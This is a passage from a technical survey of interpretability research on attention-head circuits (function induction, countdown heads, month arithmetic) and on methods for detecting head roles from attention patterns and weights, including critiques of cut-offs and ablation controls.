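The ablation results fit this account well. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Replacing the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on correct sums reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

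No single head adds one. The team inserted each head's output into a simpler prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", to see which digits it favoured. One head raised the logit of $x+1$, another suppressed $x$, and a third favoured all the digits above $x$. The outputs of nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones, added up to the function $f(x)=x+1$. A detector that tested each head for "adds one" would probably have missed most of them.

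This circuit also resembles ordinary induction less than its name suggests. In the classic design, the earlier head feeds the later head's keys, but Ye and colleagues traced the connection here through the later head's values, which determine what that head carries forward. The two circuits have similar attention patterns and a similar purpose, but they are different algorithms in the sense used earlier.

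The team also found all three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though the last-layer heads in Mistral gave weaker signals. In Llama-2, the combined function was closer to adding two, and the model solved only 6% of the single-digit problems.

Within Gemma, ablating the same six heads also reduced accuracy on four related kinds of task:

- adding a different offset, such as two, to every sum
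- giving the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice question
- shifting letters in a Caesar cipher
- adding numbers in base 8.

Some ability remained on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute there. In base-8 addition, Gemma seems to add in base 10 and then sometimes apply a shift, instead of working out when a carry requires one. On problems where both digits needed adjusting, it adjusted both in only 16 of 100 cases.

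The original circuit recovered 78.4% of the off-by-one behaviour, and adding six heads from below the cut-off raised this to 89%. The team tested only tasks that involve some kind of shift, and they do not claim the mechanism handles functions in general. A safer definition of the motif would be "carries a shift from the examples to the new case" rather than "induces a function".

### How Claude finds the end of a line

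The most detailed attempt to carry a pattern from one model to another concerns counting. It starts with *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that first appeared in October 2025. Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a fixed line width, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. This is awkward because the model receives tokens but has to keep track of characters. It must also infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit.

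Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Activations at newline tokens lay on a similar curve for the width of the line that had just ended. Certain attention heads, which the team called boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width.

A simplified version with circles shows how the comparison can work. Put the current count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ on one circle and the line width $k$ at angle $\omega k$ on another. If the head's QK matrix rotates one circle against the other by $\omega\varepsilon$, the attention score is

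$$p(i)^{\top} W_{QK}\, w(k) = \cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Within one turn of the circle, the score is highest when $k-i=\varepsilon$, meaning $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The score depends only on this difference, so the same head works for any line width. If the model stored each count as a point on a straight line, the score would be a product of the two counts and would not peak near the end of the line.

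In the residual stream, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The boundary head's QK matrix aligned them almost perfectly, at a small offset. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. Haiku needs several boundary heads with different offsets because one head alone gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, while the sum of the heads' outputs separated the whole range.

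This explanation took a lot of human judgement. The team first tried probing and patching without an attribution graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then used a graph to find features for line width and current position, which led them to the curves and the heads. They say the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time, and it is easiest when the researcher already knows which quantity to look for.

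### The countdown in Llama

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found what looks like the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Two of them had led the line-break study, so this was not an independent rediscovery. But the new study started from a different task, in which the model had to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For requested lengths up to 10 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

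To find where the model stores the target length, they paired requests that specified the same last word but different sentence lengths. They stopped the longer sentence where the shorter one would have ended, then copied activations from the shorter request into the longer one. If the logit for "telescope" rose, the copied activations had made the model more likely to end the sentence early.

The activations that mattered were at the token "-word", just after the number in the request. Patching there began to work around layer 4, where the length information arrives, and nearly stopped working after layer 18. Later tokens must therefore have received the length from that position by layer 18. Any trace that remains in later layers no longer affects when the sentence ends.

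Dunefsky and colleagues then measured how much each head in layer 18 carried from "-word" to every position in the sentence. Only heads 24, 28 and 30 stood out, and they named these countdown heads. Head 28 was most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 became active around the middle, and head 30 peaked at the very end. Their ranges overlap, and their combined output grows smoothly until just before the target length, whatever that length is. The researchers picked these heads by the size of their outputs, which is weaker evidence than the patching that located the layer.

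Unlike a request for ten words, most text does not state a target length. To test whether the model can infer one, an experiment used prompts containing several random strings of equal length, each between delimiters. The first two strings in the main prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters, while those in a second prompt had between 10 and 24. The activations at the two closing delimiters were copied from the second prompt into the first, and the model was given a third long string. The point where it first predicted a closing delimiter moved close to the shorter length, even though the main prompt still contained only long strings. The activations at the closing delimiters must therefore store the length.

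Llama also represents stated and inferred lengths in similar ways. Comparing the countdown heads' keys for requests in words, random strings and DNA sequences shows that each length in one kind of prompt best matches a particular length in another. The relationship between matching lengths is close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, so one unit in effect converts to another at a fixed rate.

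Comparing these keys with the queries, which encode the current position, shows the match with Haiku. The keys and queries both lie on curves. For heads 24 and 30, a query is most similar to the key whose length equals the current position. Head 28 is slightly skewed, so earlier positions match longer targets. As in Haiku, the similarity falls on either side of the best match and then rises slightly again, an effect called ringing.

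| Part of the pattern | Line breaks in Haiku | Requested sentences in Llama | Repeated strings in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Width of earlier lines | Number in the request | Length of earlier strings |
| Where the model stores it | Newline tokens | The token "-word" | Closing delimiters |
| Heads that compare position and target | Several boundary heads | Heads 24, 28 and 30 in layer 18 | The same three heads |
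| What comes at the end | A newline | The requested last word | A closing delimiter |

The general motif is a group of heads that compares a running position with a stored target and writes how much remains.

Finally, the researchers looked for other uses of the heads in ordinary text. They averaged layer 18's attention output at a chosen distance from the end of the requested sentences and subtracted the average at other positions. The result was a probe, a direction that should respond when an ending is close. They ran such probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chatbot conversations.

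The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes, padded cells in ASCII tables, and tweets quoted in news articles, even though nothing marked where the article stopped and the tweet began. In the conversations, the probes responded to haikus, lists of coin tosses and numbers rounded to a set number of digits. The DNA example in the Pile inspired the experiments on repeated strings.

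Several steps in this search depended on judgement. The authors chose 1.0 as the cut-off for a strong response by rule of thumb. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the passages that passed it, and the authors then picked the ones they found interesting. The examples show the variety of places where the probes respond, but not how often a strong response is a real countdown. A probe could also respond near the end of a hash without the three heads affecting the prediction there. There is causal evidence only for the random strings, so the tweets, hashes and tables are leads for further experiments.

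Dunefsky and colleagues hope that this method of starting from one circuit and looking for its other uses can be automated. The probing is already nearly automatic, but deciding which responses belong together and testing them would be harder to automate.

### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle, even though language models represent months and weekdays as points around one. The geometry of a representation therefore may not reveal the mechanism that uses it.

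They studied questions about months, weekdays and hours, along with plain sums such as "6+8=". For each task, they trained a small subspace of the residual stream so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer as if only one variable had changed. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, the subspaces for the starting month, day or hour and for the number to add worked in 93 to 99% of tests. After that block, they could cleanly separate the answer but no longer the inputs. This change happened at the same block in all the tasks.

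Sharing a layer doesn't prove that tasks share a mechanism, so the team also patched between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". These patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model oddly answered 114 instead of 14.

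The reverse patch also rules out addition on a 12-point circle, where 9 and 21 are the same point and both mean September. Patching from questions with those sums gave different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month. On the month questions Llama got wrong, the patch recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

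The sum does have a circular representation, but the circles follow the decimal system. For a total $s$, the model uses coordinates of the form

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{T}\right), \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

With $T=2$, the position on the circle shows whether the total is odd or even, and with $T=10$ it shows the last digit. Gould and colleagues' last-digit features, found in an earlier model, are a simpler form of the same idea. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition and used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. They had to amplify the intervention tenfold, and it worked much better on some prompts than on others.

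The addition was traced to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP block. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on one of the circles. This table gives the model's accuracy within one cycle of the calendar or clock, and for plain sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons active in the block | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
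|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the block's contribution on all four tasks, though the model retains some ability without them. Feucht and colleagues included neurons whose output pointed strongly enough into the subspace for the sum, and chose the cut-off by eye. They suspect that the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods, since keeping only the 28 caused errors mainly on large numbers.

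Weekdays fit the pattern less well. Patching worked best with Monday as 5, while steering with the probes worked best with Saturday as 0. The paper does not establish how the model numbers the days or how it turns 14 into February. The evidence for reuse across tasks is strong, but the paper covers only one model, so whether other models add this way remains to be tested.

### What shared geometry can establish

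These results limit what one can conclude from similar curves in two models. A researcher who saw only the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B would have guessed the wrong algorithm. That circle is clear at the position of the day in the question, but the addition happens at the final token. There, the corresponding circle for the answer does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum is complete.

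Even when networks do use their circles, they may use them in different ways, as with the two methods in *The Clock and the Pizza*. For a circle of frequency $w_k$, the pizza method multiplies the logits by an extra factor of $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. Its logits therefore depend on the difference between the two inputs as well as their sum, while the clock method gives the same logits for every pair with the same sum.

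Another reason ringing is weak evidence of a shared mechanism is that any model that fits a long ordered scale into a few dimensions may show it, whether or not the model counts down to anything. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced ringing in a simulation without a language model, by packing 100 points into six dimensions so that neighbours attracted each other and all other points repelled each other. Similar curves occur in representations of colours and years.

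Reading a quantity from a model also doesn't identify the circuit that computes it. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how many tokens remained in a response. The estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote a word that signals reconsideration, such as "Wait". Pushing activations along the probe's direction also made Llama-3.1-8B's answers to maths problems longer or shorter. The model may be using the countdown motif in another setting or tracking length in a different way, and the probe can't distinguish between the two.

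The alignment of keys and queries is better evidence than the curves, because it concerns the comparison the heads make. Together with the overlapping ranges and the storage at delimiters, it makes a good case that Haiku and Llama use the same kind of countdown. The main gap is in the evidence about the current position. Dunefsky and colleagues changed the target length and saw the predicted ending move, but their evidence about position comes from comparing activations. Gurnee and colleagues edited the position in Haiku by substituting different character counts near the end of a line, which changed whether the model broke the line. If Llama uses the same mechanism, changing the position that reaches its three heads should move the ending by the amount the alignment predicts.

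## Detecting heads by where they attend

Once a role such as the induction head has a general description, a program can look for it in models that nobody has analyzed by hand. The oldest and most widely used detectors rely on attention alone. A researcher writes a text in which a head with the role should attend to a known position, measures how much attention every head gives that position, and classifies the heads above a cut-off as having that role. This needs only a few passes through the model and no labelled data, so it is easy to repeat, as Nanda did for induction heads in about 40 models.

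### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use a typical induction score. They draw 50 random tokens and repeat the sequence once. If the positions run from 0 to 99, every token in the second half matches the one 50 places earlier. An induction head at position $i$ should attend to the token just after that earlier copy, at position $i-49$. The score is the average attention to this target:

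$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=50}^{98} A_{i,\,i-49}$$

The sum stops at position 98 because no token follows position 99 for the head to predict. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each available position $1/(i+1)$, so the chance level is the average of these values, about 0.014.

Scores for other roles use the same average with a different target.

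| Role | Target for a query at position $i$ | Target at position 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | $i-49$ | 11 |
| Duplicate-token head | $i-50$ | 10 |
| Previous-token head | $i-1$ | 59 |
| First-token head | 0 | 0 |

An off-by-one error in the code would turn the induction detector into a duplicate-token detector.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both where it attends and whether it copies. A copying score measures how far a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with other tokens. Wang and colleagues computed a version of this score by passing names through the OV matrices of their name mover heads. Li and colleagues' program checks only attention, so it finds heads that attend as induction heads do but may not copy.

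### Where to put the cut-off

Attention of 0.2 is far above chance in this test, but whether it is enough to earn the label depends on the rule. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides attention by an even spread over the text to get a ratio called selectivity. For a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on a single target, that is about 51 times the baseline in a 256-token text but about 13 times in a 64-token text. The head would pass a selectivity cut-off of 50 in the longer text and fail it in the shorter one. Selectivity cannot exceed 63 in the shorter text, so no head could pass a cut-off of 100 there.

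Xu uses 256 tokens and fixed selectivity cut-offs: 30 for any label, 50 for the induction circuit and 100 for the previous-token circuit. But some published values do not fit the formula. With 256 tokens and one target, selectivity cannot exceed 255, yet Xu lists a previous-token head in Pythia 1B at 98 million. Values this large make sense only if the program divides by the attention a head actually gives to other positions, which is nearly zero for a head that almost always attends to one position. In that case, attention of 0.2 would give a selectivity of 64 instead of 51. Anyone reusing these cut-offs should therefore copy the code as well as the formula.

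Xu chose the cut-off of 50 by ablation. The test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A returns at the end, so the correct prediction is B. In Pythia 410M, 11 heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing them reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied the same cut-off to other models and checked it afterwards. It was about right for two models but slightly too strict for Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above 50 left 5 of the original 81 correct answers, removing the six above 30 left one, and removing the 11 above 10 left none.

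Li and colleagues let the scores themselves set the cut-off. They sort the heads by score, draw a straight line from the first point on the curve to the last, and cut where the curve is farthest from the line. This is the elbow, and they look for it only among the top 20% of heads. Two limits then adjust the number of heads kept:

$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\big)$$

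Here $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. If the elbow came at 30 heads, with 22 heads above 0.1 and 12 above 0.3, the rule would keep 22. An elbow adapts to each model, but it can move when the curve changes shape. In versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned (trained further) on different tasks, the rule found 15 to 61 induction heads, and both extremes came from training on question answering. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the heads changed or only the elbow moved.

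A null-based cut-off is set from the scores that would arise by chance. Xu recomputes induction selectivity with a random position as the target, 500 times per model, and takes the 99th percentile. In Pythia 1B this was about 2, and 33 of the 128 heads exceeded it. That is 11 times as many as pass the cut-off of 50, and three times as many as it took to remove induction completely. Scoring above chance is thus a much weaker condition than performing induction, and Xu uses the cut-off of 2 only to narrow down the candidates.

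These choices produce very different counts. Li and colleagues found 24 to 26 induction heads in fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, and Balogh counted 16 in the original. Xu found five or six in another model with the same design and number of heads (144). The three models are not identical, but a statement such as "this model has 16 induction heads" is incomplete without the test and cut-off used.

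### Spectral Probe-Circuits

Xu's cut-offs belong to a method with three steps. It starts by ranking heads without reference to any task. For each head, Xu collects the output vectors at the last position of all 2,000 test sequences and stacks them in a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how large the outputs are along a set of perpendicular directions. Xu converts them into shares and computes the participation ratio:

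$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 20 if they spread equally over 20 directions. It is therefore low for a head that produces much the same output on every input and high for one whose output depends on the content. Xu subtracts 1 from the ratio at each saved training checkpoint and adds up the results, weighting each by the growth in the logarithm of the number of tokens seen. The sum favours heads whose ratio stays high. Ranking heads by how much their ratio changed would fail on Pythia models, because the ratios of their first-layer heads start near 60, when attention is still random, and then fall to between 2 and 30.

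In the second step, Xu scores the heads for six attention patterns: the four in the table above, attention to the current token, and attention to the positions two to five places back. In the third step, Xu ablates the selected heads together and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

Xu applied the method to seven model configurations, from 51 million parameters to 7 billion. The smallest was trained six times from different random starts, on children's stories modified to give a secret code and later ask for it. In one run, four first-layer heads stood out. Their participation ratios rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned this task, and they attended to the code 42 to 95 times as strongly as to an average position. Removing all four cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, but removing any one of them left it at 60% or more.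 Removing four other first-layer heads had no effect.

The ranking picked a different set of heads in each of the other five runs, mostly in the last three layers. Xu concludes that it finds each model's own circuit without labels, but a cross-check weakens this conclusion. In the second run's model, removing the four heads that the ranking had picked for it cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the four first-layer heads picked in the first run instead cut accuracy to 25%, although Xu writes in a figure caption that heads taken from another run have no effect. The only random control for the second run used heads from the last two layers, so it is unclear whether the ranking missed four important heads or whether removing almost any four first-layer heads would have done the same damage.

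In models trained on ordinary text, Xu relies mainly on the pattern scores to identify heads. Only 3 of the 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M were among the top 30 in the ranking, and ablating the six top-ranked heads reduced the model's accuracy by less than half. Xu therefore scores every head for induction, whatever its rank. This table shows the results for three models of about a billion parameters. OLMo and OLMoE are open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion on each token.

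| Model | Heads removed | Right answers out of 2,000, unchanged model | After removing the induction heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The induction heads matter in all three models, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's percentages suggest. OLMo gave only 20 right answers before any heads were removed. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 right answers. Random controls can also vary widely. When Xu removed random heads from Pythia 1B as a control for a larger set of 11 heads, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random draws gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28%, and Xu could not find the reason.

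According to Xu's abstract, the induction circuit consists of three to six heads in every model. The paper's results vary more: removing two heads was enough in Pythia 160M, while Pythia 410M required removing 11. The results support the weaker claim that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads.

### The 17 to 19% figure

Xu also reports that 17 to 19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work, regardless of the model's size. The finding is based on three models with 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. Xu says they cover an eightfold range, but the largest is 3.3 times the size of the smallest.

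The counting method also makes a steady figure likely. Xu took the top 30 of 144 heads, or the top 80 of 384, and counted how many reached a selectivity of 30 on one of the six patterns. Both groups make up 20.8% of the heads, so the result could not exceed that. A result between 17 and 19% mainly means that most top-ranked heads fit a known pattern.

A second count, the share of heads above the null-based cut-off for induction, partly supports the figure. This share was 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu accepts that the figure does not hold across families, and the Pythia 1B result shows that it does not hold throughout the Pythia family either.

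Xu's later paper on more complex tasks, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, raises an even bigger problem for the figure. With the same cut-off of 30, it classifies 43% of all heads in Pythia 160M and 58% in Pythia 410M as first-token heads. First-token attention is one of the six patterns, so the screen would select at least those percentages if applied to every head.

### Heads that attend to the first token

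A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. In trained models this is often the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed the three one-billion-parameter models through training. By the end, between 58% and 81% of their heads were first-token heads, though none of these were in the first two layers. In OLMo, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, long after induction heads had appeared.

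If a program gives each head only its highest-scoring label, it misses the other roles that some heads play. One head in Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124, so the program would label it only as a first-token head. Yet Xu found that removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on induction. Keeping a separate score for every role is safer.

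A first-token head can also be mistaken for a head that does a particular task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tests models on prompts that give the cities where two people live and end with a question about one of them. To find the heads responsible in Pythia 1B, Xu looked for attention from the end of the prompt to the correct city. Removing the top five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so these heads had hindered the task. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads. When Xu excluded all first-token heads and took the next best candidates, removing those lowered accuracy to 33%, as expected if they help.

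This filter does not work for every model. In OLMo, the top five candidates were all first-token heads, but ablating them one at a time showed that three of them helped with the task. The candidates left after filtering had almost no effect. Because OLMo has so many first-token heads, the filter excluded the ones that mattered. Xu recommends ablating every candidate separately, which takes longer but does not assume that a first-token head has no other function.

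### The same attention pattern, different effects

Other candidates attend as expected but do not cause the behaviour. Xu tested this on four tasks: the prompts about cities, indirect object identification, continuing a sequence such as a list of weekdays, and completing a range of years with a later year. For indirect object identification, Xu screened for four of the roles in the GPT-2 small circuit. A head counted as a name mover if it attended from the end of the prompt more to the right name than to the repeated one, and as an S-inhibition head if it attended more to the repeated name. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell when Xu removed each group.

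| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have heads that attend like name movers, but removing them slightly improves Pythia's performance. Removing them from OLMo lowers its score by 17 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowers it by about 10 on average, so much of the loss may have little to do with name moving. Only in OLMoE is the effect clearly larger than that of removing random heads.

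If removing a group of heads has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the group is useless. In Pythia, removing the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together made the model prefer the wrong name on average, but removing either group alone did not. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads shrank the logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed the effect.

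Xu sorts the outcomes into five categories. A group of heads can be the main cause of a behaviour, a secondary cause, a correlate that shows the pattern without causing the answer, an interferer that makes performance worse, or a null with no effect beyond chance. The only clear interferers are the heads in Pythia that attended to the cities.

No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main cause with a similar effect. The one regularity was that previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE on every task except indirect objects. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences may come from random initialization rather than the architecture or training data. A detector that labels heads by attention therefore identifies candidates for a causal test, which has to be repeated in each model.

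### What an induction score leaves out

An induction score can also miss heads that induction needs. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu screened every head at each checkpoint and found that the set of induction heads changes a great deal during training. Of all the heads in the first and final sets, only about a third are in both. One head in OLMoE fell from a selectivity of 156 to 1 after becoming a duplicate-token head, yet removing it from the finished model still lowered induction accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, out of a total of less than 5. Removing another head, which had always attended to duplicates and never scored above 1 for induction, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Removing random heads in its layer lowered it by about 0.5. By contrast, former induction heads that had become first-token heads no longer contributed.

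Xu treats duplicate detection as a normal step in induction. The pointer-based design needs it, but the classic design does not, because a previous-token head supplies the match. OLMoE may therefore use the pointer-based design, or both. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads also nearly eliminated induction, which would fit its using both. However, this test removed more heads than the test that removed the induction heads, yet Xu lists the same control figures for both, so the result needs a better control.

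Two scores with the same name may also measure different things. In *Through the Bottleneck*, Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) looked for induction heads in a small model whose heads share a compressed store of keys and values. They measured attention to positions "following a matching prefix" in 64-token passages from children's stories. The top five heads scored 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads scored above 0.94. On repeated random tokens, a score of 0.25 would suggest a weak induction head. But in a story, many tokens have no earlier copy and others have several, so even a good induction head may score low.

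Xu's formula converts the top score of 0.25 to a selectivity of about 16 in these short passages, which is too low for any label. Yet all five heads are in layer 12 and stand out clearly from the rest. Dhruvil S and colleagues suggest that the shared store causes induction heads to concentrate in one layer. This is still a guess, because they had only one model, trained once, and no ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison.

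Testing on random tokens has the opposite weakness, because a head that passes the test may do something else on real text. Li and colleagues compared the induction heads they had found with the heads that matter for translation, sentiment and question answering. They found the latter with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection carried its value from a corrupted input. They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects and listed the heads at either end.

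The overlap never exceeded 17%, but this figure is hard to interpret because it is the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either group. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was highest for answering questions about a passage, where the task's list included 19 of the 24 induction heads. That is about as many as chance would give, since the list contained 109 of the model's 144 heads. For the sentiment of film reviews, the list contained 80 heads but only 2 of the 24 induction heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance, possibly because judging a review needs hardly any copying. Passing the random-token test is therefore weak evidence that a given task will use a head.

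The test does better on real text where copying is useful. Xu selected positions in web text where the next token had already appeared. Removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy at these positions 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

### Proposing a new type of head

Balogh's study of membership-testing heads shows how much checking a new type needs. The idea comes from the Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items are in a set. It has $m$ bits, all initially off. Adding an item switches on a few bits chosen by $k$ fixed functions, and looking up an item means checking whether its bits are on. The filter never misses an item that was added, but it gives false alarms when other items happen to have switched on the same bits. After $n$ items, the false-alarm rate is roughly

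$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Balogh suspected that some heads detect whether a token has appeared before in a similar way, and wrote 100 sets of three matched sentences to find them. In each set, one sentence repeated a word, one replaced the repeat with a synonym, and one had no repeats. To qualify, a head had to attend to the first occurrence more than three times as strongly as to a baseline position, miss fewer than 10% of repeats, and give them more than 0.05 of its attention on average. Four heads in GPT-2 small easily met all three criteria.

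The formula also predicts that false alarms should increase as a text contains more different words. In Balogh's first experiment, the head that seemed to fit this prediction best later proved to be mislabelled. Texts with more different words were also longer, and only controlling for length exposed the error. A test on 761 Wikipedia passages did not reveal it, because the head attended to repeats 15 times as strongly as to other tokens, while layer-matched control heads averaged 0.6 times.

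Of the three remaining heads, only one follows the formula. Its false-alarm rate was 63% with five different words, 97% with 20 and 100% from 50 onwards. Balogh reports a perfect fit, but the formula has two adjustable numbers and only the first two measurements are below 100%, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The other two heads gave false alarms at most 4% of the time, even with 180 different words. With that many words, a Bloom filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension of the head, would give false alarms more than 94% of the time.

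Balogh replaced repeated words with others at varying distances in the model's embedding space, and all the heads responded less as the distance grew. For very similar words, the false-alarm rate was 37% in the most precise head and 85% in the least precise. Attention scores would be expected to behave this way because they compare vectors by similarity, whereas a standard Bloom filter ignores how similar two items are.

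All three heads were already known and rank among the top four duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. Balogh adds measurements of how broadly and how precisely they respond. Balogh also counts 3 such heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and 4 in Pythia-160M, but reports the length control only for GPT-2 small. Some of the heads in the other models may be false positives of the kind the control exposed.

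Ablation gives no clear sign that the heads specialise in repeats. When Balogh replaced the outputs of the four original candidates with their averages, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 9% on sentences with repeated words and by 13% on sentences without. Setting the outputs to zero raised perplexity by 14% on sentences with repeats and left it almost unchanged on the others, which on its own would suggest that the heads specialise. Balogh trusts the averaging result more, partly because the results of zeroing control heads varied widely with the choice of heads.

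## Detecting functions from the weights alone

Attention scores depend on the input text, so a head can look inactive because the text never calls for its function. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) points out that a complete survey of a head's behaviour could require running the model on all its training data, which takes a lot of compute and is often impossible because the data is not available. A detector that works on the weights needs no test inputs, so it can't miss a function because of the choice of text. But the weights only show what a head would do with a given vector, not whether that vector ever reaches the head or whether the head attends to the position that holds it.

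### Copying scores and composition scores

Elhage and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind in 2021. One gives each head a copying score. It uses the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. This matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. The score comes from the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

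$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

An eigenvector here is a mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same tokens. A head that copies everything scores 1. The score should be below zero for a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do with names.

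Three matrices for a vocabulary of two tokens show how the score works and where it can mislead:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix copies both tokens, has eigenvalues 2 and 2, and scores 1. The middle matrix swaps the tokens, has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and scores 0. The right matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it also scores 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. A head with a high score copies on average, but may not copy every token.

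The other test, the composition score, measures how strongly an earlier head $h$ feeds a later head $h'$. It multiplies their matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the factors:

$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\, W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version measures composition through the later head's key (K-composition). Transposing $W_{QK}^{h'}$ gives the version for queries, and replacing it with $W_{OV}^{h'}$ gives the version for values. The score is zero if the earlier head writes only to directions that the later head doesn't read. Unrelated matrices still overlap by chance, scoring about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

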